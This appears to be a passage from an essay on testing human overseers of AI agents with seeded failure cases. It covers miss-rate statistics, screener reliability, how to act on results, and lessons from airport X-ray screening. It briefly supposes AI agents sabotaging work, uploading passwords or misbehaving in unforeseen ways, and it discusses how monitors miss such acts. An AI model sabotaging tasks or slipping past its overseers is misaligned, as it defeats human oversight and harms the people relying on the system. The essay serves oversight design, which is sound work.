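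(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9 percent

If the team catches all 60 cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. When there are no misses, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a good estimate of this upper limit. With one miss in 60, the limit rises to about 7.7 percent. To show with the same confidence that the miss rate is below 1 percent, the team would have to catch 299 cases in a row. Sixty slight variations on one case would not count as 60 cases, because someone who recognizes the first will probably recognize them all.

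Ranking individuals also takes many cases. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners instead of luck. It took roughly 100 inserted images per screener to reach 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, before a score has consequences for the person. A standard formula gives the extra cases needed to go from 0.7 to 0.9:

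(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 3.9 times as many

An overseer who reviews 40 actions a day, 3 percent of them seeded, would need about four months to see 100 seeded cases and well over a year to see 390. Most companies should therefore pool results to judge the team, and treat one person's bad month as a reason to talk with them. When nearly everyone scores above 90 percent, the cases have become too easy to show differences between people, and someone should replace the easiest ones.

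### What the results should lead to

A team leader should decide in advance which results will lead to which changes, because it is tempting to explain away a bad score:

| Result on seeded cases | Response |
|---|---|
| People dismiss true alarms without a confirmed fact | Retrain them on convincing accounts that a correct instrument contradicts |
| People who see the reading catch far fewer of the instrument's misses than people who don't | Retrain them on cases where the instrument is wrong |
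| Scores without the instrument fall from one quarter to the next | Schedule more unaided work |
| The instrument's own hit rate falls, or it misses a kind of harm it is there to catch | Repair or replace it, and treat it as untested until then |
| After retraining, people and the instrument together still do no better than the instrument alone | Remove human approval of individual actions |

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest a quicker response, in which missing a seeded case triggers a break or a change of task. They warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to score well on the measure. Some airports reward or penalize screeners for their scores, which gives the screeners a reason to learn what inserted images look like.

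The last row of the table will be the hardest to act on, because removing a human step sounds like reducing safety. Airport screening offers a precedent, since many checkpoints have detectors that mark possible explosives on the X-ray image. At some, the screener decides whether the alarm is genuine, and at others every bag with an alarm goes straight to a further search. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested 112 professional screeners with a simulated detector. The screeners missed more knives when the detector had marked a harmless object elsewhere in the same bag. The researchers suggest automatically sending bags with alarms to a further search, or giving screeners clear instructions.

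An overseer could make the same mistake by clearing a false alarm about a deleted file and overlooking a password upload beside it. Some of the seeded cases should pair a false alarm with a real problem in this way. If people keep missing the real problem, the system should hold the whole session for investigation whenever an alarm sounds, instead of asking someone to rule on the alarm. Even when an approval step is removed, somebody must still be able to stop the agents, and the hours saved can go to reviewing plans and investigating a sample of finished work.

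### When seeded cases don't resemble real failures

One objection is that all of this measures only how well people catch fakes, and the airport evidence partly supports it. Screeners did worse with real items, and Buser and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a moderate correlation between inserted-image scores and covert test results in one dataset and none in another. The problem may be worse for AI, because guns look much the same from year to year, while a new model can misbehave in ways that nobody has thought to seed.

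A company can fix some of this. It can build its cases from real incidents and ask experienced overseers to sort a mix of seeded and real cases. If they do much better than chance, the seeded cases contain giveaways. The company can also pay outsiders to covertly try to get a harmful action past the whole system without using its stock of cases.

Testers can only seed failures that somebody has imagined, so a team that catches every seeded case may still miss a new kind of failure. A bad score is stronger evidence than a good one, because a team that misses obvious planted sabotage will probably miss subtle sabotage too. The team leader should treat the measured hit rate as an optimistic estimate, and turn every real failure that got through into new seeded cases as soon as somebody understands it.
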